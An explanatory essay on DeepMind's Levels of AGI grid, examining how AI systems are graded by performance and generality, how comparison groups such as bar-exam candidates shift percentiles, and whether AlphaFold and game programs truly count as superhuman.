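# Grading AI systems by performance and generality, and where superhuman specialists fit

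## The Levels of AGI grid and how it places a system

The Levels of AGI grid classifies AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind published it in November 2023 in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The grid has six grades of performance and two of generality, which makes twelve cells. *Levels of AGI* names existing systems for eight cells and leaves empty the four for general systems that match or beat skilled people. A version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, and the researchers revised it again in September 2025.

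*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI, the older and more familiar kind, as a system designed for one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Its glossary describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a still hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition leaves out physical work. The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the grid's eight authors, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

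*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The language model GPT-3 was an early example, and today's chatbots run on its successors. The term describes how a model is made and what it can be adapted to do, but not how well it does those tasks, which a performance scale has to measure.

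### Why a grid and not a threshold

Morris and colleagues remarked that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would probably give 100 related but different definitions. They reviewed nine published definitions. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that time were already AGIs, because they could discuss many topics, perform many tasks and work in several languages. If AGI is treated as a single threshold, the same chatbot can count as AGI under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but not under OpenAI's.

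People who disagree about what counts as AGI can still agree on which cell of the grid a system occupies. "Levels of AGI" also places the competing definitions on the grid. It puts the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig definition at the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", and OpenAI's threshold of replacing human labour three levels higher. Most older definitions, including Legg's, fit best at "Competent AGI", one level above Emerging. The paper also aims to give developers terms for comparing models and policymakers terms for writing clear criteria. A single threshold is of little use for either purpose until some system crosses it.

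Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which divides automated driving into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). They credit those levels with making clear discussion of policy and progress possible, and hoped their own would do the same for AI.

The comparison is good for the idea of a shared ladder and misleading about what the rungs measure. SAE defines its levels by the role that the design assigns to the driver and to the system, and expressly not by how either of them actually performs. A driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same logic a car that drives badly at Level 4 remains a Level 4 car, whereas in the DeepMind grid a system that does its task badly belongs in a lower row. The unit differs as well.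 An SAE level attaches to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can operate at several levels in the course of a trip, while the grid gives a general system one overall grade. Morris and colleagues themselves supply the neatest illustration of how far apart the two scales are: a fully self-driving car, SAE's Level 5, would in their view probably be a Level 4 or 5 *Narrow* AI. (They also drew up a separate scale of autonomy, which is much closer in spirit to SAE's.)

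### The rows, the columns and the systems in them

Morris and colleagues define performance as the depth of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with human-level performance on a given task. They define generality as the breadth of those capabilities, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The grid's rows grade performance and its columns grade generality. The Narrow column is for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". The General column requires a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive abilities like learning new skills". Metacognitive abilities concern one's own thinking and knowledge, and Morris and colleagues also include knowing when to ask for help.

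| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's toxicity detectors; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI; Watson; leading language models on some tasks | No system |
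| 3: Expert | At least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; Imagen and DALL-E 2 | No system |
| 4: Exceptional | At least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | No system |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | No system |

Each cell is named after its row and column, so Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, is an Exceptional Narrow AI and ChatGPT is an Emerging AGI. The bottom right cell has its own name, artificial superintelligence. Among the other entries, SHRDLU was a program from around 1970 that followed typed English instructions about a set of toy blocks, and PaLI answers questions about images. Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay, and it counts as general because humans do the work. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It is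 in the grid because "Levels of AGI" judges that it does this one task better than the world's top scientists.

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of a comparison group. For Levels 2 to 4, that group is adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, it is people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's grade can change a lot depending on who is included. Level 1 uses an unskilled person as the comparison instead, and Level 0 has no performance threshold.

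Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the first versions of the paper. The authors later renamed it "Exceptional" without changing its threshold. Both names are still in use. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists a Virtuoso level, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo as its example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

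The grid is based on six principles that its authors think any definition of AGI should meet. Two of them determine where a system is placed. One is to look at capabilities rather than processes. A system's cell doesn't depend on whether it thinks the way people do or is conscious, partly because scientists have no agreed way to measure such things. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of chess positions with an evaluation function that its engineers had tuned, while AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions with neural networks. They share a cell because their placement depends only on how well they play.

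The other principle is to assess generality and performance separately, and to require both. In response to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, "Levels of AGI" accepts that generality is crucial to AGI, but argues that a language model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough across its range. High performance is also not enough without generality, so AlphaGo would have stayed in the grid's Narrow column however strong it became at Go.

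### One grade for a system with many scores

Placing a narrow system with a single task takes one comparison, but a general system is harder to place because it may attempt thousands of tasks and do them at very different levels. Morris and colleagues define a rating as the minimum performance the system reaches over *most* tasks. A Competent AGI has to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and doing far better on some of them does not raise its rating.

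Take a fixed list of tasks, and let F(L) be the share of them on which the system reaches level L or higher. Let q be the share that counts as "most". The system's grade is the highest level L for which F(L) is at least q. Brilliance at chess and protein folding can't make up for failure at planning a week's work, as it could in an average, because the grade depends on the weaker end of the system's range. But one odd failure doesn't set the grade, as it would if the grade were the system's lowest level on any task.

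The rating then depends heavily on q, the share of tasks that counts as "most". Suppose a system is Expert at 60 of 100 tasks, Competent at 25 and Emerging at 15. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 80%, the same scores make it a Competent AGI, since it is Competent or better at 85 tasks. If it means 90%, they make it an Emerging AGI.

Morris and colleagues did not fix the share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. They write of passing "the majority" of a future benchmark, but a few lines later they expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%, because individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. That passage gives some support to both a bare majority and a figure like 95%. They also left open which tasks belong on the list and whether any, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.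 They describe all this as an open research question, which is reasonable for a first proposal, but it leaves the criteria for the general column much less well specified than the row thresholds, with their exact-looking percentiles.

Aguilera Briones (2026) reached a similar judgement in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which scores rival definitions of AGI on their fitness as public standards. The grid got a high mark for making generality an explicit axis but only a partial one for testability, because the test exists in principle but the grid doesn't specify how to run it. Aguilera Briones also pointed out that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels, so revision is left to the laboratory that wrote them. One person did the scoring and nobody else has yet repeated it, but it is hard to fault on these points.

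### How firm the placements are

*Levels of AGI* calls the example systems in its table "approximations", based on descriptions in the literature or on the authors' experience with deployed products. An unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark, which the paper does not propose. The table's placements of AlphaGo at the 99th percentile, Grammarly at the 90th and Siri at the 50th are therefore estimates.

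The rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, shows how such an estimate is made. Morris and colleagues call it Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but not Exceptional, because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible lettering. They add that in practice it may be no more than Competent, since ordinary users find it hard to write the prompts that bring out its best work. As evidence they cite user studies and marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts. These reasons are sensible, but none of them establishes a percentile. "Most people" is also a much easier group to beat than skilled adults, the comparison group for the Expert row. The same reasons could support any grade from Competent to Expert, and Morris and colleagues more or less argue for that whole range.

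"Levels of AGI" outlines a proper test for general systems. It would cover linguistic, mathematical, spatial and social abilities, creativity, and the learning of new skills, and would include open-ended tasks that need human judgement to score. It would also have to be a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. According to the paper, it would be easier to show that a system fails to reach a given level than that it reaches it, because testers need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform.

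More than two years later, the benchmark still did not exist. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Morris and Legg, describe the 2023 grid as a first step and open their own paper by stating that there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. They propose giving AI systems and a large, representative sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, which would replace the grid's estimate with a measurement.

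### Grading the language models of 2023

The chatbots of September 2023 are the only general AI systems in the table. ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 are first placed in the General column because they could take on a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Levels of AGI" then rates the best models Competent, or as good as the median skilled adult, at writing short essays and simple code, but still Emerging on most other tasks. A system's overall grade is the highest level it reaches on most tasks, so these chatbots are graded Emerging AGI.

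The same models also appear in the table under Competent Narrow AI, which lists leading language models "for a subset of tasks". The two entries are consistent because each cell applies to a system on a particular set of tasks, so a chatbot judged only on short essays counts as a narrow system. Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, credited the models with Competent "or even Expert" performance on some narrow tasks, though their overall grade remained Emerging.

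That grading is a judgement about the models of 2023 and should always be given with its date. The September 2025 revision of the paper kept it, as Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?*, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* repeated it for systems of around 2024. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Todd rated the models of early 2026 as expert at coding tasks several hours long and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. Todd also judged them still worse than almost all people at learning from long experience and at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, and so did not class them as Competent AGI.

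Under the "most tasks" rule, a model can win a gold medal in mathematics without its overall grade changing. The grade depends on the number of tasks on which the model matches the median skilled adult, and the 2023 grading did not include that count. Anyone who wants to move a newer model up a row, or keep it where it is, must first count those tasks.

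## Performance: ranking a system against people

To count those tasks, someone has to establish whether the model does each one at least as well as the median skilled adult. This requires a scoring method that works for both people and machines, a sample of people who have the skill, and the same test conditions for the people and the model.

The choice of sample alone can move a system by two levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 adults take a programming test and 80 of them program for a living. A system outscores 950 of the adults, including 32 of the programmers. That puts it at the 95th percentile of all adults but the 40th percentile of programmers. By the thresholds of the Levels of AGI grid, the system is Expert when compared with all adults but only Emerging, one level below Competent, when compared with programmers.

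The same calculation works for other skills. Let k be the share of adults who have the skill, and p the share of those adults whom the system beats. If the system also beats practically everyone without the skill, it beats a share 1 − k(1 − p) of all adults. In the example, k is 0.08 and p is 0.4, which gives 0.952; the two untrained adults who did better than the system account for the small difference from the actual share. As the skill gets rarer, p matters less. When only one adult in 100 has it, a system that loses to every practitioner is still at the 99th percentile of all adults, the threshold for Exceptional. Specialist systems often do work that few people can do at all, so a loosely chosen sample inflates their ratings more than those of most systems.

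### The change of comparison group at Level 2

The skilled-adult rule of Morris and colleagues guards against this, but only from Level 2 upwards. Level 1 uses an unskilled person, so unskilled people set the lower limit of the Emerging row and skilled adults set the upper limit. In the programming example, the row might run from 5 points, for someone who has never written code, to 75, the median programmer's score. It would include both a program that barely works and one that beats 39 of the 80 professionals. The row's wording, "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human", hardly describes the better program, which fits no row if the wording is read literally.

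Switching the comparison from all adults to those who have the skill is sensible, because someone choosing a programming tool learns little from hearing that it beats people who can't program. For a skill that nearly every adult has, such as following a conversation, the two groups are almost the same.

Deciding who has a skill is harder. The one example Morris and colleagues give, literate and fluent adults for writing in English, is broad. It includes nearly everyone who writes English, not just journalists and novelists. A programming sample chosen the same way would include hobbyists and first-year students, and the system that scored 70 might then be Competent or better. For predicting protein structures, it isn't obvious who would be in the sample. "Possess the relevant skill" could reasonably mean either basic ability or professional practice, and the two readings can lead to different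 levels.

### DALL-E 2 and the people who can draw

The main reason given for DALL-E 2's Expert grade is that it draws better than most people can, but this doesn't support the grade, however the skilled group is defined. If the group is people who draw well, DALL-E 2 could draw better than most people and still worse than everyone in the group. If the group is everyone who can draw at all, beating "most" of them means beating more than half, which is enough for Competent, but Expert requires 90%.

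A later experiment shows how much an image model's ranking depends on which people it is compared with. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, asked 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists to imagine pictures based on a series of abstract shapes and choose one to draw. A version of the image model Stable Diffusion, tuned on these drawings, worked from the same shapes, sometimes with a participant's idea in its prompt and sometimes without. The 255 raters, who did not know where the pictures came from, rated the artists highest. They rated the model about level with the non-artists when it had a human idea, and clearly below them when it had none.

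This was a different model from DALL-E 2, and the raters judged creativity, whereas Morris and colleagues meant picture quality. The study also reports average differences, not percentiles. Still, it shows that the result depends on the comparison group, since the same pictures tie with one group and lose to another. The result also depends on the judge. When Rondini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the pictures, its ratings showed no significant overall difference between human and machine work.

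### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written answers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, reported a score of 297; the pass mark ranges from 260 to 273 depending on the state. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a student average of about 68%.

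The percentile was less well supported than the score. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. Illinois used to publish percentile charts for its own, similar exam, and a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the chart for February 2019. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that February is an unusual sitting because most of the candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken the exam before. The following table gives his percentiles for a score of 300, two or three points above GPT-4's, and the level each would earn in the DeepMind grid.

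| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 300 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | Expert |
| July candidates in Illinois | 70th | Competent |
| First-time candidates | 64th | Competent |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | Emerging |

At GPT-4's actual score, the last three figures drop to about the 68th, 62nd and 45th percentiles. The 48th percentile in the paper's abstract matches the figure for a score of 300. Martínez estimated that GPT-4's score on the written half alone was at the 15th percentile of those who passed.

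The figures for first-time and successful candidates are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, used official multiple-choice results to set the first-timers' mean at 287.6, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. To estimate the figure for successful candidates, he removed first-timers who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. About 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270. That leaves 69% who pass, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of every 69 of them, or 45%.

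The most natural reading of "skilled adults" here is lawyers who have passed the exam, but that group is selected by the same score used to rank it. Someone who just passes with 270 is at the 0th percentile of this group, despite having beaten almost a third of first-time candidates. First-time candidates have typically completed seven years of higher education and can reasonably claim to be skilled adults too. Whether GPT-4 was Competent or Emerging at the bar exam therefore depends on who counts as a skilled adult, which the grid doesn't define. An Expert rating is much harder to defend. Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile when Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) covered the dispute. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used pre-pandemic results, but neither point addresses the repeaters.

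Test conditions affected GPT-4's ranking almost as much as the choice of comparison group. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, at 75.6%, and then varied the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples and a detailed format. Those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. For the written half, Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time because this produced fuller answers. Two members of the team then graded the essays without the examiners' training or official rubric. The team acknowledged that they could not replicate the official process, and published the essays for readers to judge.

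None of these percentiles carries over to current models. States began replacing the bar exam in July 2026, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing scores across the old and new versions. It also notes that states define a "first-time" candidate differently. Law professors at the University of Maryland have since made a cleaner comparison by giving OpenAI's models the same final exams as their students and grading both on the same curve, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The model o3 earned grades from A+ to B in 2025, and GPT-5.5 earned A+ to B+ a year later. However, students in a few classes at one law school are a narrow sample of people who know law.

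### A representative sample of educated adults

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a representative sample of adults that drops the requirement of skill. Participants need only an upper secondary education or higher, the equivalent of at least an American high school diploma. The researchers want the sample to cover the whole range of human ability, but they also want participants to have the knowledge that adults usually gain through schooling and use in real situations. This sample suits their purpose because they mean to measure broad faculties that every adult has, such as memory and reasoning.

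A sample of adults who finished secondary school would not suit the grading of a specialist. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 adults in the programming example didn't finish secondary school, and that none of them programs or outscored the system. Without them, the system beats 750 of 800 people, which puts it at the 94th percentile and still makes it Expert. The education requirement hardly matters because most of the remaining people can't program either. A mediocre specialist and an excellent one would both rank near the top of such a sample. Comparing them with practitioners would show the difference, and a strict enough definition of practitioner could lower the mediocre one's grade to Emerging.

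In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the world's population as the standard for human performance. They argue that claims of "human-level" performance now depend on whichever people were easy to recruit, often graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so they used questions from school assessments and reasoning tests with known human success rates. They prompted language models to estimate how the world's population would do on these questions, allowing for age, schooling, language and health.

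They checked the method by having the models infer a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international assessment of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16. The TIMSS estimates also correlated with the true success rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so by that measure the correction made the results worse. It is reasonable to want a norm for all humanity when grading broad abilities, but this one is still a model's estimate for people no one has tested. For a specialist system, it would also be an even more lenient comparison than a sample of educated adults.

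### Whether people may use tools

A working programmer has a search engine and probably an AI assistant, so comparing a system with a programmer under equal conditions could mean leaving these tools in place or taking them away. Morris and colleagues left this open and suspected that the answer depends on the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person who has modern driver assistance, since the realistic alternative to the car is a driver with some of that technology.

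Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system. They prefer to test the whole system because they expect it to become impractical to separate a model from its built-in tools. But they acknowledge that looking up historical events on the internet doesn't show how much a system or a person remembers.

Recent evaluations differ widely in how much AI help they allow human participants. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, banned AI help and enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing people's submissions with AI answers. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, people and AI systems worked with the same AI coder, but the people had to design and interpret their experiments without AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, let its human participants use the coding assistant Claude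 Code. Its AI agent scored below the better of two human attempts on most tasks. Because those people could use a strong AI model, the result doesn't show how the agent compares with an unaided person.

Tools raise the human scores and so lower the system's percentile. If people can use the system being tested, as when biologists compared with AlphaFold are free to run it, they can copy its answers and it can no longer beat them. To grade the system's own ability, it seems best to let people use the ordinary tools of their trade, but not the system itself or a close rival. A comparison meant to inform whether to adopt the system at work should include whatever people already use.

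### How recent studies build their human baselines

Several evaluations from 2026 carefully selected or prepared their human experts. *ABC-Bench* required its biologists to have a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python, and the researchers checked their résumés. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, matched experts to questions in their own subfields. The experts answered every question twice, with and without background knowledge, because the AI models did too. *TasteVal* paid each of its 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting.

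*AppSci-Bench* had only two people per task, and *TasteVal* had at least two. With two people, a system can only place at the 0th, 50th or 100th percentile. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt as its expert baseline. The best of n people drawn at random from a group falls, on average, at the n/(n + 1) point of that group, which is the 67th percentile for two people. Matching the better of two experts is therefore some evidence that a system is Competent among such experts, but little evidence that it is Expert. Raising the average to the 90th percentile would take nine people per task, and raising it to the 99th would take 99.

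Some published human baselines are not based on a sample of people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects human and AI scores from six benchmarks. One human score comes from general physicians who had to diagnose difficult cases without looking anything up. For office tasks and household chores, the human score is set at 100% because people routinely do such things. This may be a fair assumption, but it gives no spread of scores and therefore no percentile.

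Better reporting would at least let readers see these differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, tells developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also give the uncertainty in the human scores and describe any important differences between the human and AI tests. Anyone assigning a level in the grid needs the same information.

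The top of human performance is hard to measure even with a large, well-chosen sample. Burnell and colleagues define their strongest profile by the 99th percentile rather than the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They add that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. The problem is worse for Level 5, which requires a system to outperform every human.

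### Why levels can't be averaged

The level numbers, 0 to 5, rank systems but don't measure how far apart they are. By Martínez's estimates for people who passed the bar exam, a candidate reaches the Competent threshold with a little over 300 points, the Expert threshold with 340 and the Exceptional threshold with 370. Going from Competent to Expert takes nearly 40 exam points and 40 percentile points, while going from Expert to Exceptional takes 30 exam points but only 9 percentile points. The upper step is therefore about three quarters as long as the lower one in exam points but less than a quarter as long in percentile points, and the grid gives no basis for choosing between the two measures.

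Averages have the same problem. If one system is at Level 5 on one task and Level 1 on another, and a second system is at Level 3 on both, each averages 3. If the top level is relabeled 10, which keeps the levels in the same order, the first system's average rises to 5.5 while the second's stays at 3. The first system now ranks higher only because a label changed.

Romero and colleagues try to build a scale with steps of a fixed size. If a share p of the world's population can do a task, its level is −log(p) to some base B, so each step up divides the number of people who succeed by B. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at Level 1 and one in 100 at Level 2. But when they fitted B to an existing set of difficulty ratings, they got about 32 for the volume of material in a task, about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. One level up therefore greatly reduced the number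 of people who could succeed on volume, but barely changed it on comprehension. These values are rough because they rest partly on language models' estimates of human success, but they give good reason not to add up levels from different abilities without first checking what a step means in each.

The grid's "most tasks" rule for general systems avoids the difficulty, because counting the tasks at or above each level requires only an order.

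## What superhuman means for AlphaFold, game programs and calculators

AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games) and Stockfish (chess) are the three systems at Level 5 in the Narrow column of the grid. Morris and colleagues justify the rating only for AlphaFold, arguing that it predicts structures from amino acid sequences better than the world's top scientists. The best evidence for this comes from a contest in 2020.

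### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Its founders suspected that some earlier successes came from predictors who already knew the answer (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). So the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have only just solved, or are about to solve, and release only the sequences. Teams usually get three weeks to predict the structures. Assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team made each prediction. The fourteenth round, CASP14, drew 97 research groups and more than 67,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

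CASP's main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 89.5. A score near 20 is close to random, and one near 50 means the overall shape is right. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, informally treats about 90 as competitive with a laboratory experiment.

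AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's entry, had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest targets, which resemble no protein of known structure, its median was 87.0, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). Lupas and his co-authors, who helped assess the round, found that its scores on hard targets were usually above 80, while the next best were below 60. Another group did better on only four of the 96 targets.

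CASP also ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average for its target. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports total z-scores of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 90.8 for the runner-up. These totals show a large lead over that year's field, but they don't mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate as the runner-up.

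AlphaFold 2's results were so good that one assessor, who did not know which group had produced them, thought the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check for cheating with a membrane receptor whose structure they had been unable to work out from their own X-ray data for almost a decade. The group had no known structure to copy. AlphaFold 2's model of the receptor scored about 80, against about 55 for the next best groups, and it helped the researchers solve the structure readily.

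### Who the human competitor is

"Better than the world's top scientists" is ambiguous when applied to AlphaFold 2, because scientists don't work out protein structures in their heads. The comparison could be with a scientist working unaided, using other software, or running a laboratory experiment, and the result differs for each.

AlphaFold beats an unaided person, but so would a much worse program. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take 10^300 different shapes, and Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem was too hard for the human mind. The first AlphaFold, which entered CASP in 2018 and produced the best model for only about a third of the targets, would also have beaten everyone alive. Morris and colleagues seem willing to accept wins of this sort, since they write, about future general systems, that a machine with skills people fundamentally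 lack outperforms all humans by definition. If that is enough for Level 5, a system can get the grade because people are bad at the task, and we learn very little from it about how good the system is.

Scientists using other software fit the phrase much better, and AlphaFold 2 competed against them at CASP14. It beat the best of the others on nearly every target. The best of 96 competitors drawn at random would stand, on average, at about the 99th percentile of their field. CASP's entrants include many of the leading groups, so the contest is closer to a census of the serious competition than to a random sample, and it is about as close as anyone can get to checking a claim about 100% of humans.

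AlphaFold 2 was itself entered in CASP as a human group, which complicates the comparison. CASP distinguishes server groups from human groups. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* describes servers as fully automated pipelines that must submit predictions within 72 hours without seeing anyone else's. The "human" label means that people are allowed to intervene by hand. Human groups also have more time and can use the servers' predictions, which many rely on heavily. For the membrane receptor, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking entries were the output of one public server, tFold, from the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small adjustments.

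DeepMind's researchers did intervene in AlphaFold 2's CASP14 predictions, but rarely. Their most elaborate intervention involved an RNA polymerase, an enzyme 2,180 amino acids long, which CASP had divided into nine parts. When AlphaFold 2 predicted each part from its own sequence, the predictions scored 67.4 on average, and one scored only 16.6. The researchers noticed the system's low confidence, gave it evolutionary data from the full sequence, and used the improved predictions as templates for the whole enzyme. That raised the average to 85.4. They then retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, and the new version reached 86.5 without intervention. Jumper and colleagues report that the improved system also matches their overall CASP14 performance without intervention, so most of the success was due to the software. Strictly speaking, however, CASP14 compared groups of scientists,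 only one of which had AlphaFold 2.

That advantage disappeared once DeepMind released the program. At CASP15 in 2022, automatic servers took two of the top three places in single-protein prediction, the first time this had happened in any category. Yet plain runs of AlphaFold 2 finished "a little way off the best performance possible", according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*. By CASP16 in 2024, entrants could also use its successor, AlphaFold 3, on a public server. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that this server beat AlphaFold 2 on the easier targets but not on the harder ones, and that its top-ranked predictions were comparable to those of the best methods.

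People still contribute something on harder problems. *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* compares one laboratory's human entry with its own automated server on complexes of several proteins. The human entry averaged 0.626 and the server 0.542 on DockQ, a measure of how well a model fits the proteins together. The human entry also used better evolutionary data and a newer model, so human judgement doesn't explain the whole gap. The human entry did better than the AlphaFold 3 server on 17 of 33 targets, which is practically a tie. For RNA and DNA, *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that automated methods are still inferior to modelling guided by people.

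The remaining comparison is with scientists who determine structures in a laboratory. CASP can't show that a prediction is better than an experiment, because it scores predictions by how closely they agree with the experimental result. About two thirds of the CASP14 targets had a prediction that scored above 90, which puts those predictions level with laboratory work. Testing whether a prediction is better requires checking it against the raw experimental data. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes such a check on three CASP14 targets whose structures were determined by nuclear magnetic resonance. AlphaFold 2's models fitted the data as well as or better than the laboratory structures for two of the targets and worse for the third, a protein that moves a great deal.

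Crystal structures can also be misleading. One CASP assessor examined 105 amino acids where the best models disagreed with the experiment and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the models in these places are probably closer than the crystal structure to the protein's shape in a living cell.

Whether AlphaFold 2 can fairly be compared with the laboratory depends on how one words the task, because an experiment measures a protein's structure rather than predicting it from a sequence. If the task is prediction, as Morris and colleagues have it, experiments supply the structures used to score the predictions, and AlphaFold 2 earned its Level 5 in 2020, for single proteins and against the other software of that year. If the task is to find out what a protein looks like, the evidence doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 outperforms 100%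 of humans. It supports rough equality in accuracy for most of the targets and a huge advantage in speed, since DeepMind's team had its predictions within a day, while an experiment can take years.

### Chess and Go programs on either side of the line

Game programs should be easier to grade because they play against humans. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4, the 99th percentile, but don't explain why they rank them below AlphaZero and Stockfish.

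Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016, and a later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three to nothing. One would not expect these results from a player at the 99th percentile. Among 100,000 tournament players, a thousand are at or above that level, and nearly all of them would lose to the champion. A program that really is stronger than the champion outperforms everybody, so by the written definition it belongs at Level 5.

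A short match arguably doesn't prove which side is stronger. ELF OpenGo, a Go program from 2019, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, yet that record is statistically compatible with a true win rate of only 83%. Deep Blue's one-point margin over six games is much weaker evidence, so Level 4 is a defensible, cautious grade for it.

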